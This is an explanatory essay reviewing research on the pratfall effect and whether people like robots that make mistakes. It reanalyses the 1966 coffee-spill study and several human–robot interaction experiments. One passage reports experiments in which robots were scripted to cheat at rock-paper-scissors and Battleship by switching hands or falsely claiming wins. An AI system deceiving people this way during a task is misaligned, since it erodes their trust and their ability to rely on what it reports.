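# Why people sometimes prefer robots that make humanlike mistakes

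## The pratfall effect in people and why it was applied to robots

In some experiments, people like a robot better when it makes mistakes than when it performs flawlessly. The mistakes include interrupting, dropping things, forgetting what someone has told it and getting stuck on a word. The usual explanation is the pratfall effect, a finding about people that social psychologists published in 1966. A small blunder can make others like a person more if they see that person as highly able, and less if they see that person as average. The effect is named after a comic fall onto one's backside, though the blunder in the original experiment was a spilled cup of coffee.

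Researchers in human–robot interaction, the field that studies how people deal with robots, applied the finding to robots with few changes. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) cited it as a reason to expect people to like a faulty robot more, and their participants did. Other experiments have found the opposite. How well the pratfall effect explains a preference for faulty robots depends on what people's ratings of a robot measure and on what the 1966 experiment found, which is less than its reputation suggests.

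### Liking, competence, trust and reliance

Studies of faulty robots measure several things that summaries often treat as one. Likability is how pleasant and friendly people rate a robot. Perceived competence is how able or intelligent they judge it to be, regardless of its real ability. Trust is the expectation that the robot will do what it should, which researchers mostly measure by asking people. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's advice or output, for instance by following a robot down a corridor.

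People's ratings of a robot don't always predict how they will act with it. Mirnig and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem and colleagues (2015) in which people rated a correctly working robot as more trustworthy and reliable than a faulty one, but the faults made no difference to how people performed the task. They also cite Robinette and colleagues (2014), who simulated a robot that guides people out of a dangerous place. People's attitude towards the robot became significantly worse after its first error, but this did not affect their decision to follow it the next time.

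Trust also has parts that can change independently. Cognitive trust is confidence in a robot's abilities, while affective trust is emotional, closer to feeling at ease with someone. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which better cognitive performance by a robot raised cognitive trust but had no effect on affective trust. A rise in likability alone is therefore fairly narrow evidence about trust, since someone may find a clumsy robot charming and still not want it to sort their pills.

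### Kinds of error

The pratfall explanation fits some robot errors better than others. In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) reviewed 201 videos from five earlier studies and sorted the errors into social norm violations and technical failures.

A social norm violation is robot behaviour that departs from the expected course of an interaction, which psychologists call the social script. In some of the videos, a robot asked a person for directions, acknowledged a correct answer, and then asked again. A robot that looks away from the person it is talking to also breaks the script. A technical failure is an error that the user sees as a malfunction, such as a robot losing its grip on an object.

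The phrase "that the user sees" matters because, as Mirnig and colleagues point out, an engineer might consider all of these errors technical failures. A robot that asks for directions twice, for example, has something wrong in its software. Giuliani and colleagues use a distinction from research on human error to describe the difference in terms of what goes wrong in the robot. An execution failure occurs when the robot carries out an appropriate action incorrectly, and a planning failure occurs when it smoothly carries out the wrong action. Technical failures are usually execution failures, while social norm violations often arise from planning failures.

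A humanlike mistake is an error of a kind people also make, such as forgetting a name or misjudging a probability. This category overlaps with the other two. A robot bartender that takes an order and then asks for it again violates a social norm, as a distracted human bartender might. The robot that kept repeating the word "yellow" in the experiment by Mirnig and colleagues made an error that people don't make. If errors make robots likeable by making them seem human, the bartender's error should make a robot more likeable than the repetition does.

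However, even very humanlike mistakes, such as forgetting a person's preferences, can damage people's perception of a robot. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* also mentions a study that compared cognitive mistakes like this one with physical errors, such as imprecise navigation, and found that the cognitive mistakes were especially damaging.

### How the robot experiments work

The errors in the videos that Giuliani and colleagues watched were unplanned. An experiment needs deliberate errors, so that one group can interact with a faulty robot and another group with the same robot without the faults.

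To get the timing right, researchers often run a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe acts by itself. Mirnig and colleagues stood a NAO, a small humanoid robot, on a desk while a researcher operated it from behind a bookshelf. This allows experimenters to give everyone in the error group the same mistakes. But because a hidden human can follow a conversation better than most robots can, the robot may seem more capable than it is. This matters for the pratfall explanation because the 1966 theory requires an observer to think highly of the blunderer beforehand.

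After the interaction, participants fill in a questionnaire, often the Godspeed Questionnaire Series, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 for rating robots. Its likability, anthropomorphism and perceived intelligence scales are common in this literature. Each scale has five items, and participants rate the robot on each item from 1 to 5 between two opposite words. The likability scale runs from "dislike" to "like", anthropomorphism from "fake" to "natural", and perceived intelligence from "incompetent" to "competent", so the last scale also measures perceived competence. A person's score is the average of the five items. Someone who marks a robot 4, 5, 4, 4 and 3 on likability gives it a 4.0, one point above the neutral midpoint of 3.

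Anthropomorphism generally means seeing human qualities in a machine, but the questionnaire measures only how humanlike the robot seems. None of the three scales measures trust or reliance. The scales also stop at five, so if people already rate a flawless robot 4.5 for likability, a blunder can raise that score by half a point at most.

### The 1966 experiment

In *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*, Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966) conjectured that a clumsy blunder would make a very capable person more likeable. Such a person, they wrote, "may be viewed as superhuman and, therefore, distant", and the blunder would make him seem more human. A mediocre person doesn't seem distant in this way, so the same blunder should not make him more likeable.

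They tested this on 48 male students at the University of Minnesota. Each student heard one of four tape recordings of a man answering difficult questions of the sort used in College Bowl, a quiz contest for university teams. On two of the tapes he got 92% of the answers right and then, asked about himself, described an outstanding school career in and out of the classroom. On the other two he got 30% right and described an ordinary one. One tape of each pair ended with the man spilling a cup of coffee and apologising for it. The other left the spill out. The students then rated him, and the average attractiveness scores came out like this:

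| | With the blunder | Without the blunder | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Able person (92% right) | 30.2 | 20.8 | +9.4 |
| Average person (30% right) | −2.5 | 17.8 | −20.3 |

The blunder raised the abler man's rating by 9.4 points and lowered the other man's by 20.3. This is a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the blunder) depends on the level of another (ability). Its size is the difference between the two changes, 9.4 minus −20.3, or 29.7 points. The gap between the students' ratings of the two men was only 3.0 points without the blunder and 32.7 points with it.

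The interaction made the experiment famous, but it doesn't show that both halves of the pattern are real. A large enough fall in the average person's score would produce an interaction even if the able person had gained nothing. The able person's gain was not statistically significant. Its t value, the difference divided by its standard error, was 1.45, and a sample of this size needs about 2 for significance. That implies a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 22. The average person's loss of 20.3 points is roughly three times that standard error.

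The result comes mainly from the mediocre contestant's drop in attractiveness. It is fairly safe to conclude from these numbers that spilling coffee hurt his rating and did not hurt the brilliant contestant's in the same way. It is a reasonable guess that it helped the brilliant contestant. Averaged over both men, the blunder lowered attractiveness by about 5 points. This is a problem for robotics because people usually apply the brilliant contestant's gain to robots.

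### Later experiments on people

Four years later, Helmreich, Aronson and LeFan (1970) studied the question again in *To err is humanizing—sometimes*, with 120 men of high, average and low self-esteem. Overall, the blunder lowered liking. It made the able person more liked only among observers of average self-esteem. The exact pattern is somewhat uncertain because the men were divided among many combinations of observer, ability and blunder, leaving few in each comparison (about ten a side, if the groups were equal). But the experiment is hard to read as confirming a general rule that able people gain from blundering.

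Social comparison theory, the idea that people judge themselves by looking at others of similar ability, may explain why the observer's self-esteem matters. A man with high self-esteem may see the brilliant contestant as similar to himself, so that the blunder reflects on him too. A man with low self-esteem expects others to outshine him and may prefer the people he admires to seem flawless. In this account, only a man with average self-esteem has something to gain from seeing the contestant brought closer to his own level. This explanation is plausible but not established, and it differs from the original conjecture, which concerned how distant the blunderer seemed and not how the observer saw himself.

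Other work from the period fits the idea that similarity can make people judge a blunderer more harshly. Kiesler and Goldberg (1968) told observers that they were extremely similar to the person they were judging. The more similar their attitudes were to his, the more a blunder lowered their rating of him, even when he was competent.

Kay Deaux, a psychologist at Purdue University, found that the effect depended on sex. *To Err Is Humanizing*, a June 1972 university news report by Grimes, describes how she showed 193 students a filmed interview with an applicant for an important university position. There were eight tapes, one for each combination of high or low competence, blunder or no blunder, and male or female applicant. Students preferred the applicant who blundered only when the applicant was of their own sex. Among men, this held mainly for the highly competent applicant, as in 1966.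 Among women, the preference was stronger for the less competent applicant, which reverses the 1966 pattern and could not have shown up in experiments that used only men.

Deaux offered several possible reasons. People may identify more readily with their own sex, or be less tolerant of mistakes in someone with whom they cannot fully empathise. They may also hold an idealised image of the other sex that a blunder spoils. This last suggestion is hard to reconcile with Aronson's account, in which a blunder makes a highly regarded person more likeable by bringing them down to earth. Both could be true of different people, but then knowing that an observer thinks highly of someone is not enough to predict whether a blunder will increase or reduce liking.

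The evidence on severity is also mixed. In *When similarity "hurts"*, Mettee and Wilkins (1972) compared a minor and a major version of the accident. In the minor version, listeners heard a cup spill and the speaker react with anguish. In the major version, the interviewer also turned hostile and the speaker apologised profusely. For the able person, the minor blunder brought a slight, non-significant drop in liking and a small loss of respect, while the major blunder significantly raised liking without significantly reducing respect. A less able person lost more liking after the major blunder than after the minor one. The able person's result is surprising because textbooks describe the effect as one of small blunders. Listeners may have been siding with the speaker against the hostile interviewer, and the spill itself may have had little to do with it.

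Whether a blunder involves the skill on display matters a good deal for robots. Brent Jones (1987) drew this distinction in his doctoral dissertation, *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction*, calling blunders central if they involve that skill and peripheral if they do not. During a quiz, for example, a wrong answer would be central, while spilling coffee would be peripheral. Jones proposed that peripheral blunders are the most likely to attract.

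Jones then ran a quiz experiment in which the contestant was incompetent, competent or superior and the blunder was a mishap with a computer. The blunder made people like, respect and admire the incompetent and competent contestants more, but not the superior one, which is nearly the opposite of the 1966 result. Jones also tested what he called antiblunders, moments of unusual insight, and these too raised liking for only the incompetent and competent contestants. This casts some doubt on the humanising account, because unusual insight should make a person more distant. Perhaps any striking event makes observers pay closer attention to a person who had seemed unremarkable, or perhaps the superior contestant's ratings were already too high to rise.

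Research on stage magic partly addresses what happens when the flaw lies in the skill itself. Some performers hold that a trick can be too perfect for its own good. *Too perfect to be good?* tested this by showing people versions of the same trick. They enjoyed the perfect performance most and the imperfect one least, and the imperfect one also impressed and surprised them least. A version in which the magician justified the imperfection by supplying an alternative solution fell in between. The study did not test the pratfall effect directly, but its results agree with Jones's proposal that central errors are a poor way to win people over.

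Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 1966 experiment with a modern sample size. The closest is part of a study about pride, *Does incidental pride increase competency evaluation of others who appear careless?* (Saito, Motoki and colleagues, 2019). It gave 79 students at Tohoku University in Japan short written descriptions of three people, each described as "such a smart person". One carelessly spilled coffee on the floor (the small blunder), and another carelessly spilled it over himself (the big blunder). The third, the control, got coffee over himself because someone bumped into him. The average ratings of competence, warmth and attractiveness, on seven-point scales, were 4.83 for the small blunder, 4.59 for the control and 4.37 for the big blunder.

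The small blunder had a statistically significant advantage over no blunder, but only of about a fifth of a standard deviation. This result is hard to rely on, partly because all the students read the descriptions in the same order, with the small blunder first and the control last. The study also included no person of average ability, so it could not test whether the effect of a blunder depends on ability, which is what defines the pratfall effect. And the person who spilled coffee over himself, Saito and colleagues' own example of a pratfall, scored below the person who made no blunder. They suggest that a written description may leave out something important, since people in earlier studies could hear the speaker's anguish. Their two online follow-ups randomised the order but tested pride, so they do not resolve the coffee result.

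Together, the experiments on people support the view that a blunder's effect depends on who makes it and who is watching. They give much weaker support to the popular claim that competent people become more likeable when they slip up.

### From people to robots

According to the argument for applying the effect to robots, people expect a social robot to behave like a person because it talks to them and takes turns like one. They also expect it to work without error, because films and news reports tend to show robots as flawless and people are used to televisions and phones that work. A fault doesn't make a television more likeable, since nobody thinks of it as a social partner. But a social partner that never errs may seem distant, like the contestant who gets 92% of the answers right, so an error should make the robot seem more human and therefore more likeable.

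Mirnig and colleagues give the fullest argument for applying the pratfall effect to robots, but other robot researchers have made it too. *Understandable Robots* (2022), which compares polite and less polite robots, cites the 1966 experiment for the idea that errors by a "superior person with intellect" make an interaction likeable. That wording keeps the condition that the person who blunders be superior. Mirnig and colleagues drop this condition when they summarise the effect as an increase in people's attractiveness when they make a mistake. They later propose that mistakes "carry the potential of increasing the likability of any social actor", which half of the results in the 1966 table contradict.

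On whether robots meet the condition, Mirnig and colleagues cite a study by Ragni and colleagues (2016) as evidence that people generally see robots as competent and intelligent. Their own evidence is weaker. Before their robot had made any errors, it asked 45 participants for three properties that came to mind when they thought of robots. Three people mentioned precision or reliability, three mentioned intelligence, and one said that robots often make errors. Mirnig and colleagues take this as confirmation that people assume robots perform without error. Few participants volunteered the opposite, but that doesn't establish that they were in awe of the small robot on the desk.

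If the theory applies to robots, experiments can test its predictions. The first is that a blunder should make a robot more likable only if people already have reason to think it highly able, either from its reputation or from watching it do something well. A robot that seems mediocre from the start should become less likable after a mistake, and judging by the 1966 figures, its loss should be larger than an able robot's gain.

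The error should also be small and lie outside the task. A robot that gives excellent directions but mispronounces a street name is like the quiz contestant who spilled his coffee, while one that sends people the wrong way has failed at its task. The students in Minnesota lost nothing when a stranger on tape spilled his drink, whereas people who work with a robot may have to wait, repeat themselves or redo the job when it makes a mistake.

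Then there is the mechanism. On Aronson's account the blunder raises liking because it humanises, so ratings of anthropomorphism should go up along with likability, and the increase in anthropomorphism should account for the increase in likability. In a large enough study, that means the people who came to see the robot as more human should be the ones who came to like it more. If likability rises while anthropomorphism stays flat, something else is probably at work. People may be amused by the error, or relieved that the machine is no threat to them, and neither requires them to see it as any more human. (Seeming more human isn't always an advantage for a machine either, if there is an uncanny valley, the proposed dip in liking for machines that are almost but not quite human.)

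How errors affect perceived competence is harder to predict. Mirnig and colleagues expected errors to make their robot seem less intelligent even as people liked it more. A modest drop in perceived intelligence is compatible with the pratfall effect, as long as the robot still seems able afterwards. A large drop would make the robot more like the average contestant, whose rating fell 20 points after he spilled his coffee.

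The results for women, for men of high self-esteem and for people judging the opposite sex suggest that the effect will also depend on who is judging. If Deaux was right that people forgive blunders mainly in those they identify with, they may not forgive a robot's. An explanation based on social comparison suggests the opposite, since few people measure their own worth against a machine and its mistakes should not embarrass them.

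A full test would need four groups, as in the 1966 experiment: an able robot and a mediocre one, each with and without the error. An experiment that compares a single robot with and without errors tests only one level of ability. If people like that robot more when it errs, we still don't know whether they would have liked a less impressive robot less for the same error.

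## Laboratory experiments in which the erring robot was liked more

Mirnig and colleagues had 45 participants each spend about twelve minutes with a NAO robot in a laboratory at the University of Salzburg. Most were university students who had hardly dealt with robots before. The robot made eight deliberate errors with 21 of the participants and none with the other 24.

In Mirnig and colleagues' experiment, the people who met the faulty robot liked it more. The paper also discusses four earlier experiments, but given what each of them measured, they do not appear to support this finding.

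### The interview and the LEGO tasks

NAO is 58 centimetres tall and one of the most widely used social robots in research, according to Amirova, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues (2021), in *10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research*. In Salzburg each participant stood about a metre and a half away from it. First it asked ten questions, such as whether the person would like a robot to help with household chores. Then it set ten building tasks with LEGO blocks. The first three questions and the first two tasks contained no errors for anyone, so even people in the error group saw the robot work properly before it went wrong. The remaining questions and tasks came in random order, and for the error group eight of them went like this:

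| Part | What the robot did | Kind of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interview | Waited 15 seconds before speaking again | Social norm violation |
| Interview | Started speaking after 2.5 seconds, cutting the person off | Social norm violation |
| Interview | Broke off partway through the word "interacted" | Technical failure |
| Interview | Repeated a sentence six times | Technical failure |
| LEGO | Told the person to throw three blocks on the floor | Social norm violation |
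| LEGO | Waited 15 seconds before speaking again | Social norm violation |
| LEGO | Repeated the word "yellow" as if stuck in a loop | Technical failure |
| LEGO | Tried to grasp the person's LEGO picture and failed | Technical failure |

Even the robot that made no errors was a little capricious. In the first building task it had every participant stack the single-coloured blocks, then said the colours didn't match what it had imagined and asked them to take the stack apart again. The erring robot was therefore compared with one that already had some character.

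All 21 people in the error group noticed errors; 18 reacted visibly, and the other three mentioned the errors afterwards. The long pauses were the easiest to miss, mostly because people were still busy with their bricks. People also tolerated the robot's faulty behavior. Of the 19 whose sessions were on video, 17 threw the blocks on the floor as instructed and two placed them there. When the robot failed to grip the picture they had made for it, people repeated the command "grasp!" about four times on average.

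Afterwards they rated the robot on three of the Godspeed scales. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which show how widely individual ratings spread around the average:

| | With errors | Without errors | Difference | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likability | 4.30 (0.49) | 3.93 (0.70) | +0.37 | 0.044 |
| Anthropomorphism | 1.97 (0.66) | 2.33 (0.78) | −0.36 | 0.109 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.33 (0.62) | 3.23 (0.76) | +0.10 | 0.723 |

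The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the errors had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, only the difference in likability is significant. Both groups liked the robot, and the errors made it slightly more likable.

The extra liking didn't extend to robots in general. Mirnig and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots, and scores on its three scales didn't differ significantly between the groups after the session.

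### How firm the likability result is

The 0.37-point gap divided by the typical spread of the scores, about 0.61, gives a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of about 0.6. By convention, this is a medium effect, as is the r of 0.30 that Mirnig and colleagues report. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, running from almost zero to about 0.74 points.

Mirnig and colleagues tested three scales. If the robot's errors had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one p value below 0.05 would be up to about 14%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.017 here. The likability result had a p value of 0.044, so it is not significant after the correction.

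It seems fair to treat the likability result as suggestive. Mirnig and colleagues specifically predicted that the erring robot would be more likable, and some statisticians would test a prediction like that without the correction. But they made two other predictions from the same reasoning, that the robot would seem more humanlike and less intelligent, and both failed.

The small size of the groups is a bigger problem. If the true effect equals the observed d of 0.6, an experiment with groups of 21 and 24 would reach p < 0.05 only about half the time, and would pass the Bonferroni threshold about one time in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at 0.05, an experiment would need about 45 people in each group, which is twice as many people as this one had.

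Significant effects found in small groups also tend to be overestimates. With this many people, a difference much below a d of 0.6 would not have been significant. If the true d were 0.3, the rise in likability would be significant only if it were overestimated about twofold. So the 0.37 points may well be too high, even if faulty robots really are more likable.

A direct replication would settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published one between 2020 and 2026. Krabbes, Queck and colleagues describe a fairly close design in *To err makes human*, an undated conference abstract. People took a quiz with help from a NAO robot that answered wrongly as often as the average person, more often, or less often. The researchers set the human error rate by giving the quiz to people online beforehand, and they also varied whether the robot spoke in a dominant or a submissive way. This tests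 humanlike mistakes better than a robot stuck on "yellow" does, because the number of errors is based on how often people err. If people like erring robots because errors make them seem human, the robot with the average person's error rate should seem the most human of the three. But the abstract gives no results, and the measures it lists include anthropomorphism, trust and blame but not likability, so the study could not confirm or overturn the Salzburg finding.

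### Liking rose and anthropomorphism didn't

Mirnig and colleagues conclude that their work "successfully proves the existence" of the pratfall effect in human–robot interaction. Their own figures make this hard to accept, because anthropomorphism should have gone up if the errors had worked by humanising the robot, but it went down by about half a standard deviation.

That drop was not significant, so it does not show that errors made the robot seem more mechanical. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of less than 0.1. If the errors did make the robot seem more human, the effect was too small to explain a rise of 0.37 in likability.

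Mirnig and colleagues suggest that the robot's mostly random gestures may have kept anthropomorphism ratings low in both groups. Both averages are low, but a score of 2.33 on a scale that runs up to 5 leaves plenty of room to rise, and random gestures in both groups don't explain why the faulty robot scored lower.

The closing interviews gave a similar result. When a researcher asked the error group what they had thought of the mistakes, ten people said something positive and seven something negative. The positive comments included "funny" and "friendly", and one person was glad that the robot hadn't made the mistakes look like the participant's own. Another welcomed the errors because they made the robot less human, and said that a perfectly smooth interaction would have been scary because it would have been "too human-like". This is the opposite of the pratfall account, in which errors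 make a robot more likable by making it seem more human.

Participants rated the erring robot about as intelligent as the error-free one, which surprised Mirnig and colleagues because it had made eight errors in twelve minutes. They suggest that the errors lay outside the robot's task. This is only partly convincing, because although losing its grip on a LEGO picture has little to do with interviewing well, interrupting the interviewee and getting stuck halfway through an instruction do. A simpler possibility is that the errors seldom stopped anyone from doing what the robot asked. With groups this small, the data are also compatible with a modest drop in perceived intelligence, of up to about 0.3 points.

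### Gestures that contradict speech

Anthropomorphism did rise in an earlier experiment. Salem, Eyssel and colleagues (2013), in *To Err is Human(-like)*, asked 62 people in Bielefeld to imagine helping a friend move house. For about five minutes, each person unpacked a box of nine kitchen items while a Honda humanoid robot told them where each one belonged.

For one group the robot spoke without moving. For another it also made 21 gestures that matched its words. For the last group, 11 of the 21 gestures contradicted the words, so that the robot might say "put it up there" while pointing down. The words alone contained everything a person needed to finish the job. The average ratings, on five-point scales, were these:

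| | No gestures | Matching gestures | Partly contradictory gestures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanlikeness | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Likability | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
| Closeness and enjoyment | 3.23 | 3.75 | 3.92 |
| Would like to live with the robot | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |

The robot with contradictory gestures scored highest in all four rows, and its lead over the motionless robot was significant in each. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of errors, because the motionless robot made no gestures at all. Compared with the robot with matching gestures, which differed only in making no mistakes, the gains in likability and humanlikeness were not significant, and the gain in people's wish to live with the robot was borderline (p = 0.05).

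The likability gain is nonetheless about as large as in Salzburg, at 0.44 points, again a d of roughly 0.6, with about 20 people in each group. With samples this small, a real effect of that size will often reach significance in one study and miss it in another, as happened here. Roughly pooling the two experiments gives a d of 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.0. This figure is not reliable, since the two studies used different likability questions and people discuss them together because both came out positive. But it is a reason to take the effect on liking more seriously than either study alone would justify.

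Taken together, the two experiments give less support to the idea that errors make a robot likable by making it seem human. In Bielefeld, Salem and colleagues' robot made mistakes that people also make, such as pointing left while saying "right", and it was rated as more humanlike when it did. In Salzburg, half of the errors were technical failures that no person would commit, and the erring robot was rated lower on anthropomorphism. If seeming human were what made the robots likable, likability should have fallen in Salzburg, but it rose by a similar amount in both experiments.

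The humanlikeness measure used in Bielefeld also overlaps with liking. It averages ten traits that psychologists associate with human nature, including "friendly" and "sociable" but also "distractible", "impatient" and "nervous". Rating the robot as friendlier therefore raised its humanlikeness score. A robot that points the wrong way may also score higher because it seems distractible, even if it doesn't seem much like a person.

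Salem and colleagues also suggest that people liked the robot more because it had become unpredictable. People tend to attribute intentions to things they can't predict, because this helps them make sense of what is happening. Several participants approached the experimenter afterwards to say that the robot was "cheeky" or was "trying to fool" them. They thought the robot was teasing them rather than making a mistake, whereas nobody in Minnesota thought the quiz contestant had spilled his coffee as a joke.

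People who saw contradictory gestures misplaced or gave up on about 11% of the objects, an average of one item each. In the group with matching gestures, the figure was under 3%, or one item for every four people. The people who saw contradictory gestures also rated their own competence lower, at 4.05 against 4.67, yet gave the robot the highest ratings of the three groups. They had done worse, but the robot had misled them, and some may have blamed themselves for its errors. One of Mirnig and colleagues' participants said as much about the Salzburg robot, "I thought I had made a mistake".

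### Opponents that err or cheat

In *Errare humanum est* (Ragni, Rudenko and colleagues, 2016), people competed in a reasoning task and a memory task against a robot, which either made errors or made none. According to Mirnig and colleagues, people who faced the erring robot enjoyed the interaction more. But they also rated it as less competent, reliable, intelligent and superior, and performed worse on the tasks themselves.

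The low ratings of ability fit the distinction between errors inside and outside the skill on display. A robot that gets a memory question wrong in a memory contest has shown that its memory is poor, whereas the Salzburg robot had shown no comparable weakness. *Understandable Robots* cites the two experiments side by side to illustrate these different outcomes. The enjoyment is harder to interpret. Mirnig and colleagues count the experiment as further confirmation of the pratfall effect, but enjoying a game is different from liking one's opponent. Most people would rather play chess against someone they can beat. A robot's error gives the human a chance to win, which would make the contest more fun even if nobody's opinion of the robot improved.

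It isn't obvious why people performed worse against the faulty robot. They may have relaxed because they no longer felt pressed, or its errors may have distracted them. As in Bielefeld, people did worse in the session they preferred.

Short and colleagues (2010) had people play rock-paper-scissors against a robot. It played fairly with some people. With others it sometimes cheated, either by claiming a win after losing or by switching its hand to the winning gesture after seeing theirs. The people it cheated talked to it more, especially those who saw it switch its hand. The robot wrongly declared itself the winner in both cases, but people tended to take the false claim for a malfunction and the switched hand for deliberate cheating.

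Short and colleagues' experiment found greater engagement when there was cheating in the games, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that people prefer imperfect robots. Greater engagement can simply mean that people have something to complain about. *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) reports that Short and colleagues' participants rated the games with cheating as less fair and less honest.

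In a larger follow-up, *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), 80 people at Yale played 30 rounds of the game against a NAO. Twice in the middle of the game, when it lost a round, the robot did something unusual. For 20 people it cheated by changing its hand, for 20 it swore, for 20 it told them that they still "suck at this game", and for the other 20 it only paused to stretch its hand.

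People who faced the cheating robot spoke 35% of all their words in those two rounds. People whose robot stretched its hand spoke 6.5% of theirs, about the share expected from any two of the thirty rounds. After the game, the people who had been cheated were also more likely to describe their robot as having beliefs, intentions or desires. Yet they rated it as less fair and less honest than any of the other three groups rated theirs, and one complained of its "smug attitude", so seeing a mind in a faulty robot is not enough to make people like it.

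Ullman and colleagues found a similar split with video. They showed 179 people clips of either a man or a NAO robot playing the board game Battleship. In the dishonest version, the player moved a ship out of the line of fire. On a seven-point scale, the robot's trustworthiness fell from 5.63 when it played honestly to 2.36 when it cheated. Its perceived intelligence rose slightly, from 4.95 to 5.22, while the man's fell slightly when he cheated. Ullman and colleagues suggest that people found cheating surprisingly clever for a robot.

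### Early and late slips of the tongue

Gompei and Umemuro (2015), in *A Robot's Slip of the Tongue*, studied clearly humanlike errors. They had 44 students at a science and engineering university in Japan chat with a NAO robot about winter food for two or three minutes on each of two days. On one day the robot made four slips of the tongue, such as saying "akatatai" for "atatakai" (warm) and then correcting itself. Half the students heard the slips on the first day and half on the second.

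The students who heard the slips on the second day felt more familiar with the robot that day, meaning they found it more approachable and easier to get close to. Those who heard them on the first day felt about equally familiar with it on both days. Gompei and Umemuro infer that a robot should avoid slips early in a relationship and might gain from a few later. The interaction behind this advice reached only p < 0.10, short of the usual threshold, though the advice seems sensible and resembles the 1966 theory, in which a person has to impress before a blunder can help.

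The design also has a more serious problem: everyone who heard the slips on the second day was meeting the robot for the second time, and people often feel more at ease with someone they have met before. If a second meeting raises familiarity by itself, the second-day group will seem to have warmed to the slips. The interaction that Gompei and Umemuro report is arithmetically the same as the difference between the two days, averaged over both groups. The overall effect of the slips, which cancels out the difference between days, was not significant for familiarity.

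Overall, the slips made students rate the robot as significantly less sincere (p < 0.01). Gompei and Umemuro used "sincerity" as a label for a cluster of ratings that moved together, mainly "considerate", "friendly" and "affable", which are close to what other studies call likability. The clearest result of this experiment, which people cite in favour of robot errors, is therefore that the errors made the robot seem less friendly.

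Gompei and Umemuro also tested whether some kinds of people might respond better to slips. They split the students into high and low scorers on each of twelve attitudes towards robots and analysed each half separately. In two of the 24 subgroups, the robot with slips seemed more familiar, again at p < 0.10. Students in both subgroups had rather fixed ideas of what robots should be like, and the researchers suggest that a slip pleasantly surprised them. However, 24 tests at that threshold would produce two or three such results on average even if slips had no effect.

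### Amusement, surprise and novelty

If errors don't make robots likable by making them seem human, the most obvious alternative is that people find the errors amusing. People often laughed when the Salzburg robot went wrong, and some called its mistakes funny. Amusement would explain why people forgave a robot that got stuck on "yellow".

A robot's response to its own error can make the error funnier. In *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025), robots that spoke in response to their own errors came across as funnier and more relatable and got more laughs, and swearing tended to work best. This shows that people can enjoy a robot's failure, but the benefit came from the remark, so it doesn't follow that the robot would have been less likable if it hadn't failed.

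Other evidence fits the amusement explanation less well. In Gompei and Umemuro's experiment, the slips didn't significantly change how amusing, exciting or interesting the robot seemed. Perhaps a mispronounced word that the robot corrects at once isn't very funny. In Yasuda and colleagues' experiment, the swearing and the insults amused people more often than the cheating did, so breaking a social norm can be funny. A direct test would be to check whether the people who laughed most at a faulty robot also liked it most. Mirnig and colleagues had the data for this, since they counted every smile and laugh on video and had each person's likability score, but with only 19 people on video the test would have been weak.

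Surprise is a less satisfactory explanation, because it doesn't predict whether people will like the robot more or less. Salem and colleagues' robot surprised people and they liked it, but the cheating robot at Yale also surprised people and some of them were angry. Surprise probably makes people pay attention and look for a reason, and their feelings then depend on the reason they find. They may think a robot that points the wrong way is playing around, but that one that changes its hand after seeing theirs is trying to win.

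Mirnig and colleagues acknowledge novelty as a limitation of their study. Most of their participants had never interacted with a robot, and some were probably too captivated to lose patience. Novelty can't explain the difference between the groups on its own, since the flawless robot was just as new to the people who met it. But it may explain why the errors did so little harm, because people learn something the first time they see a robot get stuck and stop learning from it after many repetitions.

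*Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) provides some evidence of what happens later, from observations of people ordering from an error-prone coffee robot. Among those who came back, 71% tended to stop recording it, and 43% disengaged, for instance by walking away or looking at their phones while it worked. Judging by the percentages, this group probably had only seven people or a small multiple of seven, and people might lose interest just as quickly in a coffee robot that never fails. Some of those who had seen the robot fail before reacted when it succeeded, with a thumbs-up or a remark like "oh it worked this time", which suggests they had come to expect failure.

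Of these explanations, I think amusement fits the Salzburg result best, with novelty making people patient enough to be amused. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial.

### Short meetings with little at stake

The experiments with the most favourable results barely tested people's patience. The Salzburg session lasted twelve minutes and the Bielefeld session lasted five. In each, people met the robot only once. Most had little or no experience with robots, so they had no earlier failures to hold against it.

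The errors also had almost no consequences for the participants. In Salzburg, they had to sit through a couple of 15-second waits and some repetition, and pick a few blocks up off the floor. In Bielefeld, an eggcup went into the wrong drawer of a kitchen that belonged to nobody. People who played against Ragni and colleagues' robot performed worse, but they could only lose a game. None of the participants needed the robot to do anything that would matter to them after the session.

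Higher stakes might change the result. *A matter of consequences* combined an interactive story, which 154 people followed, with a smaller study in which six people met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors damaged trust more when they had severe consequences, and also when they came at the start of the interaction. The positive experiments covered only the start of an interaction, yet people still liked the robots. Either the low stakes made up for the bad timing, or liking a robot was a poor indicator of trusting it. Neither Mirnig and colleagues nor Salem and colleagues asked about trust directly.

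Even in the Salzburg experiment, where people liked the erring robot more, seven participants said they would fix the faults when a researcher asked what they would change about the interaction.

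## Experiments with robots that forget, misjudge and reason badly like people

A few researchers have tested whether people warm to robots that share their own failings by giving robots human faults, such as forgetting a name, making excuses after losing a game or misjudging a probability. These faults test the idea more directly than getting stuck on the word "yellow", which is not much like a human failing.

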